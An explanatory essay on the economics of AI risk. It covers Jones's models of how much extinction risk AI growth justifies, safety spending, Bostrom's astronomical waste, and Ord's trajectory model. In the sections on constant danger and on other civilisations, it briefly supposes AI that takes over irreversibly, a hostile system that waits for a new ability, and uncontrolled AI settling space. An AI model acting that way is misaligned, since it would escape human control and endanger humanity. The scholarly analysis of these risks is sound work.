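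AI can speed up medicine without shortening individual trials, by raising the share of drugs that succeed. About nine in ten drugs that enter human trials fail. If better design raised the success rate from 10 percent to 50 percent, the same trials would yield five times as many treatments. A large acceleration is therefore credible for diseases where trials give results in a year or two, but much less credible for ageing, where Scott, Ellison and Sinclair find the greatest value.

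Delaying AI by a year can delay cures by a year even when drug trials are slow. If a drug needs six years of testing after AI designs it, designing it a year later still postpones the cure by a year. The delay does less harm when hospitals and regulators are already working through a long queue of promising drugs, because new designs would only have joined the end of it. In that case, patients would gain more from faster trials and approvals than from earlier AI.

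## Growth against extinction risk in Charles Jones's models

Dollar estimates of faster growth leave out the chance that the same technology kills everyone. Charles Jones, the Stanford economist who expects weak links to slow AI's effect on growth, asks how much extinction risk AI-driven growth could justify in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), published in *American Economic Review: Insights* in 2024. The answer depends mostly on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer.

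### When to switch the AI off

In the first model, a planner (an imaginary decision-maker who maximises everyone's expected welfare) chooses how many years, T, to run an AI. Each year raises consumption at rate g and carries a constant chance λ of killing everyone. For simplicity, all the growth and danger arrive at once. Humanity survives with probability e^(−λT), and the survivors' consumption stays at C = e^(gT) times today's level forever.

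Welfare depends on consumption through a utility function that economists commonly use:

u(C) = B + C^(1 − η)/(1 − η)

As in the Ramsey rule, η is the curvature of utility. When η is 1, the second term becomes the natural logarithm of C. Death has a utility of zero, so the constant B determines how much better it is to be alive.

Jones chooses B to match what Americans pay for safety. Spreading the $10 million value of a statistical life over 40 remaining years, without discounting, gives $250,000 a year, about six times the average consumption of $40,000. This makes B equal to 6 when the curvature is 1, 7 when it is 2, and 6.5 when it is 3.

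Suppose the planner runs the AI for one more short period. The extra danger costs λ × u(C) in expected welfare, and the extra growth adds g × C × u′(C), where u′(C) is the welfare from one more unit of consumption. The planner stops when the two are equal, which gives

u(C)/(C × u′(C)) = g/λ

The left side is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. It starts at 6 and rises as people get richer, because their lives get better and extra consumption adds less to them. The planner therefore runs the AI until a year of life is worth g/λ years of consumption. Population size and the discount rate don't affect this stopping point, since they scale the gain and the loss equally.

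Jones assumes that AI raises growth to 10 percent a year, five times the American average, and carries a 1 percent yearly risk of extinction. He chose the risk figure to illustrate the trade-off, not as an estimate. With these numbers, the planner stops using AI when a year of life is worth ten years of consumption.

| Curvature of utility | Years the AI runs | Consumption multiplied by | Total extinction risk accepted |
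|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 | 33 percent |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4 percent |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2 percent |

If the yearly risk is 2 percent, the planner never switches the AI on, whatever the curvature, because the ratio g/λ is then 5 and a year of life is already worth 6. The cut-off is a yearly risk of about 1.7 percent, so with a curvature of 1, a small increase in the estimated risk is enough to change the planner's choice from 40 years of rapid growth to never using the AI.

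Tom Houlden's extension of *The AI Dilemma* gives a more extreme example, in which AI raises growth to 30 percent a year at a 1 percent yearly risk of extinction. The planner stops using AI when a year of life is worth 30 years of consumption. This happens after 80 years with a curvature of 1, by which time the cumulative risk of extinction is 55 percent, and after five years with a curvature of 2, when the risk is just under 5 percent. In the latter case, tripling the growth rate prolongs the use of AI by less than six months, because people become rich sooner and then have little reason to keep accepting the risk.

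### Why unlimited wealth justifies so little risk

When curvature is above 1, utility can't exceed B. With a curvature of 2, an average American today has a utility of 6 and could never get above 7, even with infinite wealth. That person already has most of the utility they could ever have, and extinction would destroy all of it.

In a fuller model, Jones lets growth unfold over time and makes the choice all or nothing. The planner either launches the AI, with a single immediate chance of killing everyone, or never launches it. Without AI, consumption grows by 2 percent a year and 1 percent of people die each year. Future welfare counts for 1 percent less each year after allowing for births, and for another 1 percent less because of those deaths. With a curvature of 2, a future with growth rate g is then worth

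7/0.02 − 1/(0.02 + g)

The future is worth 325 at 2 percent growth and about 342 at 10 percent. Launching AI is worthwhile as long as the chance of survival times 342 exceeds 325, so the planner accepts a risk of up to 4.9 percent. If AI instead delivered infinite consumption on its first day, the future would be worth 350, and the tolerable risk would rise only to 7.1 percent.

With a curvature of 1 or less, utility has no ceiling, and the planner would accept any chance of extinction short of certainty in return for infinite consumption. Jones finds this unappealing and points out that economists mostly use values above 1. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, reach a similar result with different scenarios, in which AI takes over the main decisions in the economy. At realistic levels of risk aversion, their planner may prefer not to develop such AI if the extinction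 risk can't be removed, and only unbounded utility reverses this.

Bounded utility doesn't guarantee caution, though. At Freeman and Groom's curvature of 1.25, the tolerable risk in the full model rises to about 17 percent for 10 percent growth and 32 percent for infinite consumption. Utility is still bounded, but the ceiling is 10 and people today are at 6, so they have much more to gain. The 5 percent figure depends on a curvature near 2, which Nordhaus, but not Stern, used for climate change.

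### Longer lives

More consumption can't raise utility past the ceiling, but longer lives give people more years to enjoy what they consume. Jones therefore considers an AI that also cuts mortality from 1 percent a year to 0.5 percent, which raises life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. The table shows the largest risk worth accepting in each case.

| Curvature | 10 percent growth | 10 percent growth, mortality halved | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, mortality halved |
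|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35 percent | 57 percent | 93 percent | 95 percent |
| 2 | 4.9 percent | 29 percent | 7.1 percent | 30 percent |
| 3 | 1.9 percent | 26.5 percent | 2.6 percent | 27 percent |

With a curvature of 2 or 3, nearly all the increase comes from the extra years. At a combined discount and death rate of 2 percent, the future counts as 50 years of life at full value, compared with about 67 at 1.5 percent. A planner who cared only about years of life would accept a 25 percent chance of losing everything to move from 50 to 67, and consumption raises that chance by only a few percentage points.

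The calculation treats a 10 percent chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 10 percent of the population. Each individual faces the same risk of dying in both cases. Jones acknowledges that many people think extinction is worse, a view that would lower the cut-offs.

The result also depends on how the planner counts future people. When Jones discounts the future much less, the tolerable risk for infinite consumption falls to 3.1 percent at a curvature of 2, because the future lost to extinction counts for more. If the AI also halves mortality, the tolerable risk rises to 91 percent. The model holds the birth rate constant, so lower mortality makes the population grow half a percentage point faster forever. After 10,000 years, the population would be about five billion trillion times larger than without AI. A planner who values every additional person equally would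 accept almost any extinction risk for that larger population, so the high tolerable risk has little to do with the benefits of curing diseases.

Jones replies with an example in which the same number of people are born each year however long they live. Doubling their lifespan doubles the population once, and without discounting the planner accepts an extinction risk of up to 50 percent. In Houlden's version, people discount their own later years at 1 percent, while the planner can separately give later generations almost full weight. For an AI that brings infinite consumption and doubles life expectancy, the highest acceptable risk is about 25 percent. Giving future generations more weight hardly changes this limit, because every generation faces the same trade between a longer life and no life. These figures are more believable than 91 percent.

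Houlden also shows that if running the AI makes the population grow at a rate n, the stopping ratio changes from g/λ to g/(λ − n). With a 1 percent yearly risk, 0.5 percent yearly population growth has the same effect as halving that risk. Once n reaches λ, running the AI for another year always looks worthwhile, no matter how many years it has already run. On a person-affecting view, the additional people would not offset the risk to those already alive.

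### Growth without AI

The first model assumes that the economy stops growing when the planner switches the AI off. Houlden replaces this with 2 percent growth and spreads the risk over the years in which the AI runs. With a curvature of 1, the stopping rule then becomes

u(C) + g₀/δ = (g − g₀)/λ

Here g₀ is growth without AI and δ is the planner's discount rate. Ordinary growth reduces what the AI adds, and it makes survival more valuable because the survivors' descendants will be richer even without AI. At a 5 percent discount rate, the planner runs the AI for 16 years instead of 40. Using a curvature of 1.01, Houlden finds that the running time falls from 37 years to 15.

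Once ordinary growth is added, the discount rate matters a great deal, though it had no effect in the original model. With AI growth at 10 percent and a yearly risk of 1 percent, a planner with a curvature of 1 never runs the AI if the discount rate is 1 percent or lower. With a curvature of 2, the AI stays off at any discount rate below 7 percent. Houlden describes the overall effect of ordinary growth as modest, which is fair when AI brings 30 percent growth. In that case, with a curvature of 2 and a 4 percent discount rate, adding ordinary growth shortens the AI's run from five years to about 3.4. But when AI brings only 10 percent growth, adding ordinary growth changes whether the planner runs the AI at all.

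### Waiting for a safer launch

The cut-offs only compare launching now with never launching, but the full model can also show whether a short delay is worthwhile. With a curvature of 2, AI growth of 10 percent and a 4 percent chance of extinction at launch, launching now beats never launching, since the risk is below the 4.9 percent cut-off. But if another year of safety work would lower the risk by more than about 0.12 percentage points, waiting that year is better still. During the delay people go on living and the economy grows by 2 percent, so they lose only part of what the AI would have added.

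If the AI would also halve mortality, the break-even risk reduction rises to about 0.58 points. With a curvature of 1.01 and no change in mortality, it is about 0.64 points. A planner might therefore accept a large risk if the only alternative is never having the technology, but still want to wait a year for a fairly small improvement in safety.

Houlden studied a six-month pause that cuts the yearly risk of running the AI from 1 percent to either 0.95 or 0.9 percent, with AI growth at 30 percent. Houlden calculates that the pause helps only when curvature is low and either the discount rate is low or the pause cuts the risk to 0.9 percent. The gain is then as much as 3.27 percent of the discounted value of the future. In the other cases the pause reduces welfare, in some by around 0.4 percent.

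Houlden's results for higher utility curvature look too pessimistic about pausing. Solving the model as described, with a curvature of 2 and a 4 percent discount rate, gives a loss of about 0.1 percent from the six-month delay. Lowering the yearly risk to 0.9 percent gains about 0.3 percent, so the pause is worthwhile. The loss is small because people with strongly curved utility gain little from faster growth, and little from having it six months sooner.

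Houlden also calculated how long a pause would be best if each year of waiting cut the yearly risk by 10 or 20 percent. In the original results, a pause was justified only if risk fell quickly and either the curvature or the discount rate was low. In August 2025, Houlden reported that a coding error had affected these results and that, with the error corrected, pausing is best in more cases. At a curvature of 2 and a 4 percent discount rate, a 10 percent yearly decline in risk justifies a pause of about five years.

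Safety progress therefore changes the answer more than giving extra weight to later generations does. But Houlden assumes that the risk falls simply because time passes, and notes that a pause would need to come with investment in safety research.

### How much to spend on safety

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), Jones assumes that someone will develop advanced AI and asks how much people should pay to make it safer. American agencies value a statistical life at about 10 million dollars. At that value, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth 100,000 dollars per person, which is more than the annual American GDP per person of about 85,000 dollars. If the risk arises at some point in the next two decades, people would be willing to pay about 5 percent of GDP a year to remove it. This calculation gives no value to future generations.

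Jones compares this with the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up nearly 4 percent of GDP in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3 percent. The comparison shows that people will make large economic sacrifices to avoid death, although Jones doesn't argue that 4 percent was the right amount.

Being willing to pay for safety is only useful if money can buy it. In the model, spending removes part of the risk, with diminishing returns. If x is total spending, measured in years of GDP, the remaining risk is

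R₀ × [(1 − φ) + φ × (1 − ξ)^x]

R₀ is the risk without any spending, φ is the share of that risk that spending could remove, and ξ is the share of the removable part that spending one year's GDP would eliminate. Jones starts with a 1 percent risk over ten years and sets φ and ξ at one half. Half a percentage point of risk then remains no matter how much people spend, and spending a year's GDP reduces the total from 1 percent to 0.75 percent.

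In the model, the best level of spending is 15.8 percent of GDP a year for ten years, which lowers the risk to 0.67 percent. It falls to 8.3 percent of GDP if the initial risk is only 0.5 percent, or to 5.9 percent if spending can remove only a fifth of the risk. It rises to 29.5 percent if people also care about one future generation as large as their own.

Nobody knows how well the spending would work, so Jones ran 10 million simulations with different values. The initial risk ranged from 0 to 2 percent, the share of it that spending could remove ranged from none to all, and the value of a life ranged from $5 million to $15 million. The best level of spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP a year and was at least 1 percent in 65 percent of the simulations. In a third of the simulations, the best level was zero, because the risk was small or spending could do little to reduce it.

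However, these results are inconsistent with the value of life that Jones starts from. In the baseline, spending a year of GDP costs about $85,000 per person and lowers extinction risk by a quarter of a percentage point. At $10 million per life, that reduction is worth only $25,000. The spending still appears worthwhile because the calculation mixes units. It measures the value of life in years of consumption but spending in ten-year periods, so spending appears to cost a tenth of what it actually does.

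With both in years, the best spending is zero in the baseline and in most of the simulated cases. It becomes positive once the initial risk exceeds about 2.4 percent. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of the existential risk was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question. At a 5 percent risk, the corrected calculation gives spending of about 8 percent of GDP a year. Large spending is therefore still justified for someone who accepts the researchers' estimates, but the claim that a 1 percent risk is enough depends on safety work being more effective than the baseline assumes.

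Safety spending may well be more effective than the formula predicts, because the first few billion dollars could pay for obvious precautions that nobody has yet taken. The formula is calibrated to a whole year of GDP, so it barely accounts for such bargains. In slides from August 2025, Jones says that spending about 100 billion dollars, a third of 1 percent of American GDP, is straightforward to justify. That is roughly 290 dollars per American, which is worth spending if it lowers each person's risk of death by 0.003 percentage points. Spending 1 percent of GDP a year for a decade would have to lower the risk by about 0.09 points to be worthwhile, between two and three times the reduction that the baseline formula predicts.

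The same value of life can be used to estimate how much a delay must reduce extinction risk to be worthwhile. In the earlier example of growth arriving a year late, the loss was about 3 trillion dollars if the economy eventually caught up, or nearly 9,000 dollars per American. The delay would break even if it lowered the risk of extinction by about 0.09 percentage points. If the economy never caught up and the loss was 33 trillion dollars, the break-even reduction would be about 1 percentage point. Counting the delay to medical treatments would raise both break-even reductions.

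### A constant danger and a single planner

The stopping rule assumes that the danger stays the same every year and ends when the planner switches off the AI. Growiec and Prettner expect that people could not reverse an AI takeover. They also describe a risk that builds up unnoticed, or a hostile system that waits until it gains a new ability. In those cases the planner can't get a few years of growth and then stop, so the all-or-nothing version of the model is more realistic. Both versions leave out the possibility that faster growth shortens a dangerous period.

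A planner may also be unsure how dangerous the AI is. Suppose the AI is equally likely to be completely safe or to carry a 2 percent yearly risk. The average risk is still 1 percent at the start, but each year of survival makes it more likely that the AI is safe. With 10 percent growth and a curvature of 1, the planner now never stops, and accepts a total risk that approaches 50 percent. With a curvature of 2, the planner stops after five years instead of 4.5. The assumption of a constant danger therefore matters much less with a curvature of 2, where the value of extra consumption falls faster as people get richer.

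No single planner controls AI, and competing developers have weaker reasons to be careful. Jones called their situation a prisoner's dilemma in an interview with Gilson (2026) for the Stanford Graduate School of Business. Each laboratory expects the others to go ahead regardless, so it seems to gain little by slowing down alone. In *Existential Risk and Growth in AI Races* (2026), Currie likewise finds that racing teams may invest less in safety than a planner would, though a team with a large enough lead can sometimes choose the best level of safety and still win. Jones suggests taxing AI chips to fund safety research.

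In *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?*, an article from Stanford's economic policy institute, Jones remarks that AI entrepreneurs, who may be the ones deciding, may tolerate more risk than the average person. Poorer countries might also accept more risk than rich ones, since extra income is worth more to them. With a utility curvature of 2, a year of life for someone with half the average American consumption is worth 2.5 years of their own consumption. That person would gain from running the AI at a 2 percent yearly risk, which the average American would refuse.

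### Values of life outside the evidence

The formula fails for people much poorer than the average American. With a curvature of 2, utility is 7 − 1/C, which is negative when consumption is below a seventh of the American average, or about $5,700 a year. Taken literally, the formula implies that a large part of the world's population would be better off dead. With a curvature of 3, the threshold rises to about $11,000. Jones fits the curve only to the average American, so the model can't support conclusions about the whole world without a different curve for low incomes.

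Even the finding that a 2 percent yearly risk rules out running the AI is uncertain, because it depends on the figure used for average consumption. The 2025 paper uses 56,000 dollars instead of 40,000, which makes a year of life worth 4.5 years of consumption instead of 6. The highest yearly risk at which the planner would run the AI at all then rises from 1.7 to 2.2 percent, so a 2 percent risk becomes acceptable.

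Evidence is even scarcer at very high levels of consumption. At 55 times today's consumption, a curvature of 1 implies that a year of life is worth $22 million, while a curvature of 2 implies about $845 million. We can't use wage data from dangerous jobs to determine which estimate is closer to the truth, because nobody in the data is that rich.

Besides moving people closer to the ceiling on utility, AI may raise it by inventing new products. Houlden reports this objection from the economist Philip Trammell, who points out that an infinitely rich person today can probably live better than one a thousand years ago, because many of the best things to buy, such as modern medicines, did not exist then. In the full model, with a curvature of 2 and 10 percent growth, raising the ceiling from 7 to 8 in the world with AI would increase the tolerable risk from 4.9 to 17 percent.

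## Bostrom's 2003 estimate of lives lost to delayed space settlement

In most of Jones's calculations, people born centuries from now hardly count, because the planner discounts their welfare. *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) gives them the same weight as people alive today and assumes that many of them would live around other stars. An advanced civilisation could use the energy those stars give off to support happy lives. Until someone collects that energy, it is lost, and the people it could have supported never exist.

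### Counting the lives

The estimate covers the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies around our own, which holds about 10^13 (ten trillion) stars. Bostrom supposes that people there live as minds running on computers. A planet-sized computer powered by one star could perform about 10^42 operations per second, and a human brain performs at most about 10^17. The number of minds that could run at the same time is therefore

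10^13 × 10^42 / 10^17 = 10^38

If each mind lives for a hundred years, a century's delay loses 10^38 lives. A century has about 3 billion seconds, so the loss is roughly 3 × 10^28 lives per second, which Bostrom rounds up to 10^29.

Some readers doubt that a computer could be conscious, so Bostrom also gives a figure for ordinary biological people. If about 10^10 of them could live around an average star, the supercluster could hold 10^23. More than 10^13 lives would then be lost for each second of delay, which is over a thousand times the world's present population.

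Bostrom wanted a lower bound, so he set aside a much higher estimate by the astronomer Milan Ćirković, who put the loss at 10^46 lives per century. Ćirković had assumed that a civilisation could use all the energy now going to waste, which no known technology comes close to doing. Bostrom's own inputs are still guesses, and his figure of 10^10 people per star is not based on a calculation, but his argument requires only that the numbers be huge.

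### Why the argument favours safety

Bostrom argues from these figures that a utilitarian, who wants as much total well-being as possible, should put reducing existential risk ahead of hurrying technology along. Bringing settlement forward by one second would do more good than almost any charity could, but an existential catastrophe would prevent settlement altogether. Galaxies last for billions of years, while any delay people could realistically cause would last years or decades. Bostrom calculates that lowering existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

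Bostrom does not show the arithmetic, but the figure implies a future of about a billion years, since 1 percent of a billion is 10 million. The table shows the calculation for both versions of the estimate under that assumption.

| Quantity | Simulated minds | Biological people |
|---|---|---|
| Lives lost per year of delay | 10^36 | 10^21 |
| Lives in a billion-year future | 10^45 | 10^30 |
| Expected lives saved by cutting existential risk by one percentage point | 10^43 | 10^28 |
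| Years of delay that would cancel this gain | 10 million | 10 million |

The two versions differ by a factor of a quadrillion in the number of lives, but the last row is the same. The number of stars and the speed of the computers change the lives lost to a delay and to a catastrophe by the same factor, so they cancel out, and the last row depends only on the length of the future. A year's delay loses about a billionth of that future, as in the earlier example of a billion-year plateau.

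Bostrom concludes that utilitarians should simply minimise existential risk, and that even the slightest effect on it outweighs any effect on timing. Taken literally, this is too strong, because lowering the risk by one in a trillion would not justify a year's delay. But his conclusion holds for any noticeable reduction if the assumption of a billion-year future is correct.

Bostrom also says that his conclusion survives some discounting of future welfare. But even at Stern's rate of 0.1 percent a year, cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of only about ten years, instead of 10 million. A constant yearly chance of extinction after settlement would have the same effect as discounting, so a billion-year future requires that chance to fall to about one in a billion.

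### How fast the reachable universe shrinks

A billionth per year comes from an assumed end date. Physicists can measure another kind of loss directly: the expansion of the universe carries distant galaxies away, and eventually even light sent from here can't catch them. In 2021, Ord, in *The Edges of Our Universe*, calculated how quickly this happens. Everything that people could ever affect lies within a sphere whose radius is now 16.5 billion light years, measured by the present distances of the galaxies. The radius shrinks by about one light year each year. Volume depends on the cube of the radius, so the share lost each year is

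3 / 16.5 billion ≈ 1 / 5 billion

The sphere contains around 20 billion galaxies, and about three of them become unreachable each year, or thousands of stars every second. A delay of a million years would lose about 0.02 percent of the galaxies, and a delay of 100 million years about 2 percent. The loss becomes large only as the delay approaches a billion years, when it would reach a fifth. After about 150 billion years, people could reach only the 55 galaxies bound to ours by gravity.

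Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, gives the same yearly share and argues that the share is what matters, even though losing whole galaxies sounds staggering. A year's delay is worthwhile if it raises the chance of surviving until launch by one part in 5 billion, or improves what people do in each galaxy by that much. It is also worthwhile if it makes spacecraft faster by one part in 16 billion, because the volume within reach grows with the cube of the speed.

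The AI researcher Christiano (2013), in *Astronomical waste*, reached a similar figure without any cosmological calculation. The universe has existed for more than 10 billion years, so its natural processes are unlikely to be destroying much more than one part in 10 billion of its potential value each year. Ord's measured loss is about twice that, so Christiano's figure works better as a rule of thumb than as a strict limit. EA Forum's *Astronomical waste*, an encyclopedia entry, uses the figure to compare a decade's delay with a 0.1 percent existential risk. The delay loses about a billionth of the future's value, while the risk loses a thousandth, which is a million times as much.

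| Source of the loss | Share lost per year | Delay that loses as much as one percentage point of existential risk |
|---|---|---|
| A future that ends on a fixed date a billion years away (implied by Bostrom) | 1 in 1 billion | 10 million years |
| Galaxies moving out of reach (Ord) | 1 in 5 billion | 50 million years |
| Rule of thumb from the age of the universe (Christiano) | 1 in 10 billion | 100 million years |

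The first two losses are separate, so a careful estimate would include both. But the estimate of the first is probably too high. The smallest stars burn for trillions of years, and if people used them to the end, a year's delay would reduce the available time by about a trillionth, or not at all if the end date were delayed equally.

The wasted starlight may not matter much either. Stars radiate less than 0.1 percent of their mass as light, and Ord notes that dropping matter into a black hole could release 5.7 percent of its mass as energy. A civilisation that learned to do that could get about a trillion times as much energy from the sun as the sun radiates in a year.

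Waiting might even make computing more efficient, because the least energy a computer needs to erase a bit of information is proportional to its temperature, and the universe is cooling. In 500 billion years, the same energy might in principle power a trillion times as much computing as now. Charles Bennett, Robin Hanson and Jess Riedel have questioned this strategy, and hardware that works at such temperatures may be impossible to build. But if the strategy works, most simulated lives would be lived in the very distant future, and starting to settle space a century late would lose hardly any of them.

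All this assumes the standard account of cosmic expansion is correct. If the expansion stopped accelerating, there might be no limit to the number of galaxies people could reach, and delay would do even less harm. If it accelerated more strongly than the standard account predicts, it would eventually tear apart galaxies, planets and atoms. Current measurements don't rule this out, but they imply it is at least about a hundred billion years away, much longer than Bostrom's argument needs.

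### People who are alive now

Bostrom reaches a different conclusion for utilitarians who take a person-affecting view. If nobody alive in 2003 lives long enough to benefit from space settlement, he reasons, extinction would take about 40 years of life from each of roughly 6 billion people, or 240 billion life-years in all. He considers this loss comparable to other great tragedies, such as poverty and disease. Reducing existential risk would then be very important, but it would no longer outweigh everything else.

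He then argues that some people alive today might still benefit, if researchers learned to stop ageing within their lifetimes. He thinks it would be overconfident to put the chance of this below 1 percent, because technological forecasts are so often wrong. Even a small chance of living for billions of years could be worth an enormous amount, as long as extra years and greater mental powers don't quickly lose their value. Bostrom sees no clear reason why they would, although extra money soon does for most people.

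On these assumptions, people still have a strong reason to avoid extinction, since it would take away their chance of a very long life. But dying of old age before the technology arrives would also take away that chance. A person-affecting utilitarian must therefore balance safety against speed, while a utilitarian who also counts people who might exist in the future should always choose safety.

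The paper doesn't quantify this balance, and Bostrom did so only in 2026. A rough calculation shows how different it is. If everyone alive when the technology arrives gains the same very long life, each year of delay means that 0.75% of people die before they can benefit. Cutting existential risk by one percentage point then justifies a delay of up to about 16 months. The length of the new lives cancels out, just as the number of stars did before.

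### Whether more resources mean more value

Bostrom's totals assume that twice as many happy lives are twice as good. *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), a paper from Forethought, a research group that studies how AI could shape the long-term future, describes an implication of this assumption. If value is proportional to resources, an ideal civilisation filling the Milky Way would achieve only one 20-billionth of the value that was possible. Many people would instead say that a hundred billion free and happy people living in our solar system is already close to the best that humanity could do.

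On that second view, value has a ceiling, and distant galaxies add almost nothing. The astronomical totals become irrelevant, but the case for safety over speed gets stronger. Suppose value is R/(R + K), where R is the quantity of resources people use and K is the quantity that gets them halfway to the ceiling. If R is a million times K, losing a billionth of the resources reduces value by only a millionth of a billionth, while extinction still eliminates all of it. If the ceiling instead applies to each moment separately, people can't make a year better but can add more years, so a year's delay loses one year out of the whole future, as before.

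Forethought doubts that a low ceiling makes sense in any case. If the ceiling applies to the value of the whole universe, which may contain far more than we can see, humanity's contribution is a tiny part of the total, and the curve is nearly a straight line over so small a range. A ceiling on humanity's own contribution avoids this problem but raises others, such as how to weigh good things against bad ones.

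The size of the future matters when someone compares it with the interests of people alive now. Bostrom's lower estimate of the potential lives lost in a single second of delay is more than 100,000 times the number of people who now die in a year. If someone gives some weight to both person-affecting and impersonal views and simply adds up lives, the future will outweigh present interests on every question. It won't for someone who accepts a low ceiling on the total value of future lives, and who therefore has more reason to care how many people die during a delay.

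### Whether people could settle other galaxies

*Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) makes the most detailed case that people could settle other galaxies. It describes small probes that would fly to other galaxies, land on an asteroid and build copies of themselves from the material there. Launching enough probes to begin settling the whole reachable universe would take about six hours of the sun's energy. The design relies on two broad assumptions: that people will eventually be able to reproduce anything found in nature, including things that copy themselves, and that any task a person can do can be automated.

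The most doubtful figure is the weight of the part that copies itself. Armstrong and Sandberg assume 30 grams, because a one-gram acorn can build an oak. An older, more cautious design weighs 500 tons. With that design, a probe using nuclear fission to slow down from half the speed of light would weigh around 500 million tons instead of 35 tons. The energy needed would rise from six hours of sunlight to more than 10,000 years, which is still brief compared with the life of the sun. Copying errors could also damage later generations of probes, but *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025) points out that the probes would keep spreading as long as they multiplied faster than they failed.

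At a tenth of the speed of light, ships could reach only a thousandth of the matter they could reach at light speed. But Ord finds that the share lost to each year of delay is nearly the same at any speed above about 2 percent of the speed of light. Even if nobody ever leaves the solar system, Earth should remain habitable for roughly another billion years, so a year's delay would still lose about a billionth of the future. Bostrom's preference for safety therefore depends only on a long future, although his count of lives assumes space settlement.

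### Whether others would use the stars instead

If humanity died out, another civilisation might settle the same galaxies. Bostrom mentions this in a footnote as a reason to count only the nearby supercluster. *Other Civilizations Would Recover 84+% of Our Cosmic Resources* estimates that others would eventually take 84 percent of what humanity would have used, or 64 percent on more cautious assumptions. If they used it equally well, preventing extinction would be worth only 16 or 36 percent as much as Bostrom thought. Reducing the risk by one percentage point would still justify a delay of 1.6 to 3.6 million years, even if each year of delay lost as much value as before.

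Those percentages depend on a disputed theory of choice, which says people should decide as if they were also choosing for exact copies of themselves elsewhere in the universe. Universes with many civilisations contain more copies, so the calculation gives them more weight. If people count only what their own actions cause, the estimate mostly no longer holds, and the stars humanity could have settled would probably stay empty.

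The estimate also applies better to an asteroid or a pandemic than to an AI catastrophe. An AI that destroyed humanity might settle space itself and leave nothing for anyone else. *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive* includes uncontrolled AI among the possible settlers and warns that settlement by such an AI may be worse than settlement by humanity's descendants.

Delay could also lose humanity more galaxies if rival civilizations claimed them first. In *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture*, the astronomer Kipping (2026) uses the fact that nobody has overrun our galaxy to set an upper limit on how common aggressive settlers can be. He finds that if they spread at a tenth of the speed of light, more than about one such civilization per million galaxies would have filled half the universe by now. Near the speed of light, the limit is about one per billion.

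At those limits, the nearest rivals would be roughly one billion or ten billion light years away. If both sides set out at about the same time, they would meet halfway, and a year's delay would move the border towards us by half the distance the rival covers in a year. If we ignore the expansion of space, humanity would lose about three parts in 10 billion of its territory in either case. Competition would therefore roughly double Ord's estimate of the yearly loss, but the total would still be below a billionth.

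### Whether this universe is too small to matter

Wei Dai, a writer on decision theory, raised a stranger doubt in 2014 and restated it in *Beyond Astronomical Waste* (2018). Physicists once thought the universe might support unlimited computing, but current estimates put the limit at around 10^120 operations. A person might care partly about the total number of happy lives and partly about ordinary personal goals. Before learning how large the universe was, these two sides could have agreed that the utilitarian side would give up its influence if the universe turned out to be small and gain influence if it turned out to be vast. The universe now looks small compared with one that allows unlimited computing, so perhaps the person should honour the bargain and stop caring about stars that go unused.

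An obvious objection is that nobody made the bargain. Wei Dai's suggestion requires people to keep agreements they would have made if they had thought of them in time, and he accepts that a utilitarian may refuse. The bargain also concerns only how much influence the utilitarian side should have. With whatever influence it kept, that side would still favour a year's delay that lowered existential risk by more than a billionth.

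In the later essay, Wei Dai looks for value beyond this universe. For example, we might be living in a simulation run by beings in a much richer universe, and our descendants might find a way to influence what happens there. He thinks a mistake in philosophy could easily waste such an opportunity, so he wants advanced AI to be as good at philosophy as at everything else.

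## Toby Ord's model of shifting humanity's whole trajectory by a year

Bostrom's comparison of delay with catastrophe depends on how long the future lasts and hardly at all on how many stars people settle. Ord explains why using a general model in which all of humanity's progress comes earlier or later. In some versions of the model, a delay leaves humanity slightly better off even if it doesn't make anyone safer.

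### Value as the area under a curve

Ord's model represents humanity's trajectory as a curve showing the value humanity realises per year over time. The area under the curve, from today until humanity ends, is the total value of the future. If the future lasts τ years and an average year has value m, this total is m × τ.

Ord puts value on the vertical axis of his graph, so the worth of any change equals the area between the old line and the new one. Earlier graphs by Bostrom and others showed humanity's technological capacity. Those graphs can illustrate stagnation or collapse, but the area under their lines has no particular meaning.

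For a classical utilitarian, the height of the line is the happiness minus the suffering of everyone alive at that moment. People with other views of value can also count knowledge, art, or equality among those living at the same time. In *Existential risk, and an alternative framework*, an online discussion of the chapter, Ord explains that the line should record benefits when people enjoy them. If people today lay the foundations of a utopia that begins in a hundred years, the line rises in a hundred years.

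The model assumes that value can be at least roughly added up, and that each bit of it belongs to a particular time, so that the worth of one century doesn't depend on what happens in another. The second assumption rules out judging history by the average well-being of everyone who ever lives, because then whether an extra century of fairly happy people is good would depend on how happy the ancient Egyptians were. It also rules out the view that each new life adds less value the more people have already lived, as well as any ceiling on the total value of the future. The model allows a ceiling on the value of each moment, and it is compatible with the total view, some person-affecting views, and critical-level views, which count only well-being above some threshold.

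Ord also warns that the model covers only value. Someone who thinks it wrong to gamble with people's lives without their consent has to weigh that objection separately.

Rejecting pure time preference also lets Ord study effects more than a century away, which would count for almost nothing at ordinary discount rates. Restricting the model to futures of finite length lets him ask how the value of a change grows as the future gets longer.

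### The value of arriving a year early or late

An advancement moves humanity's whole trajectory to an earlier date. Suppose humanity suddenly became a year more advanced in science, medicine, wealth and morals, and everything then continued as it would have. People would skip the first year of the original future and live through the rest a year sooner.

What happens at the other end depends on what finishes humanity off. If the end date is fixed, for example because the sun burns out, people reach the old final level a year early and get an extra year there. Let v₀ be the value of a year now, v₁ the value of a year at the end, and s the number of years by which the trajectory shifts. The gain is then approximately

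(v₁ − v₀) × s

If progress itself brings about the end, for example through a dangerous invention, the end moves forward as well. People still skip the first year, but they get nothing in return, so the change is about

−v₀ × s

Ord's 2024 essay *On the Value of Advancing Progress* compares this second case to skipping a good early track on an album that keeps improving. The listener reaches the best songs sooner but hears the same music minus one song.

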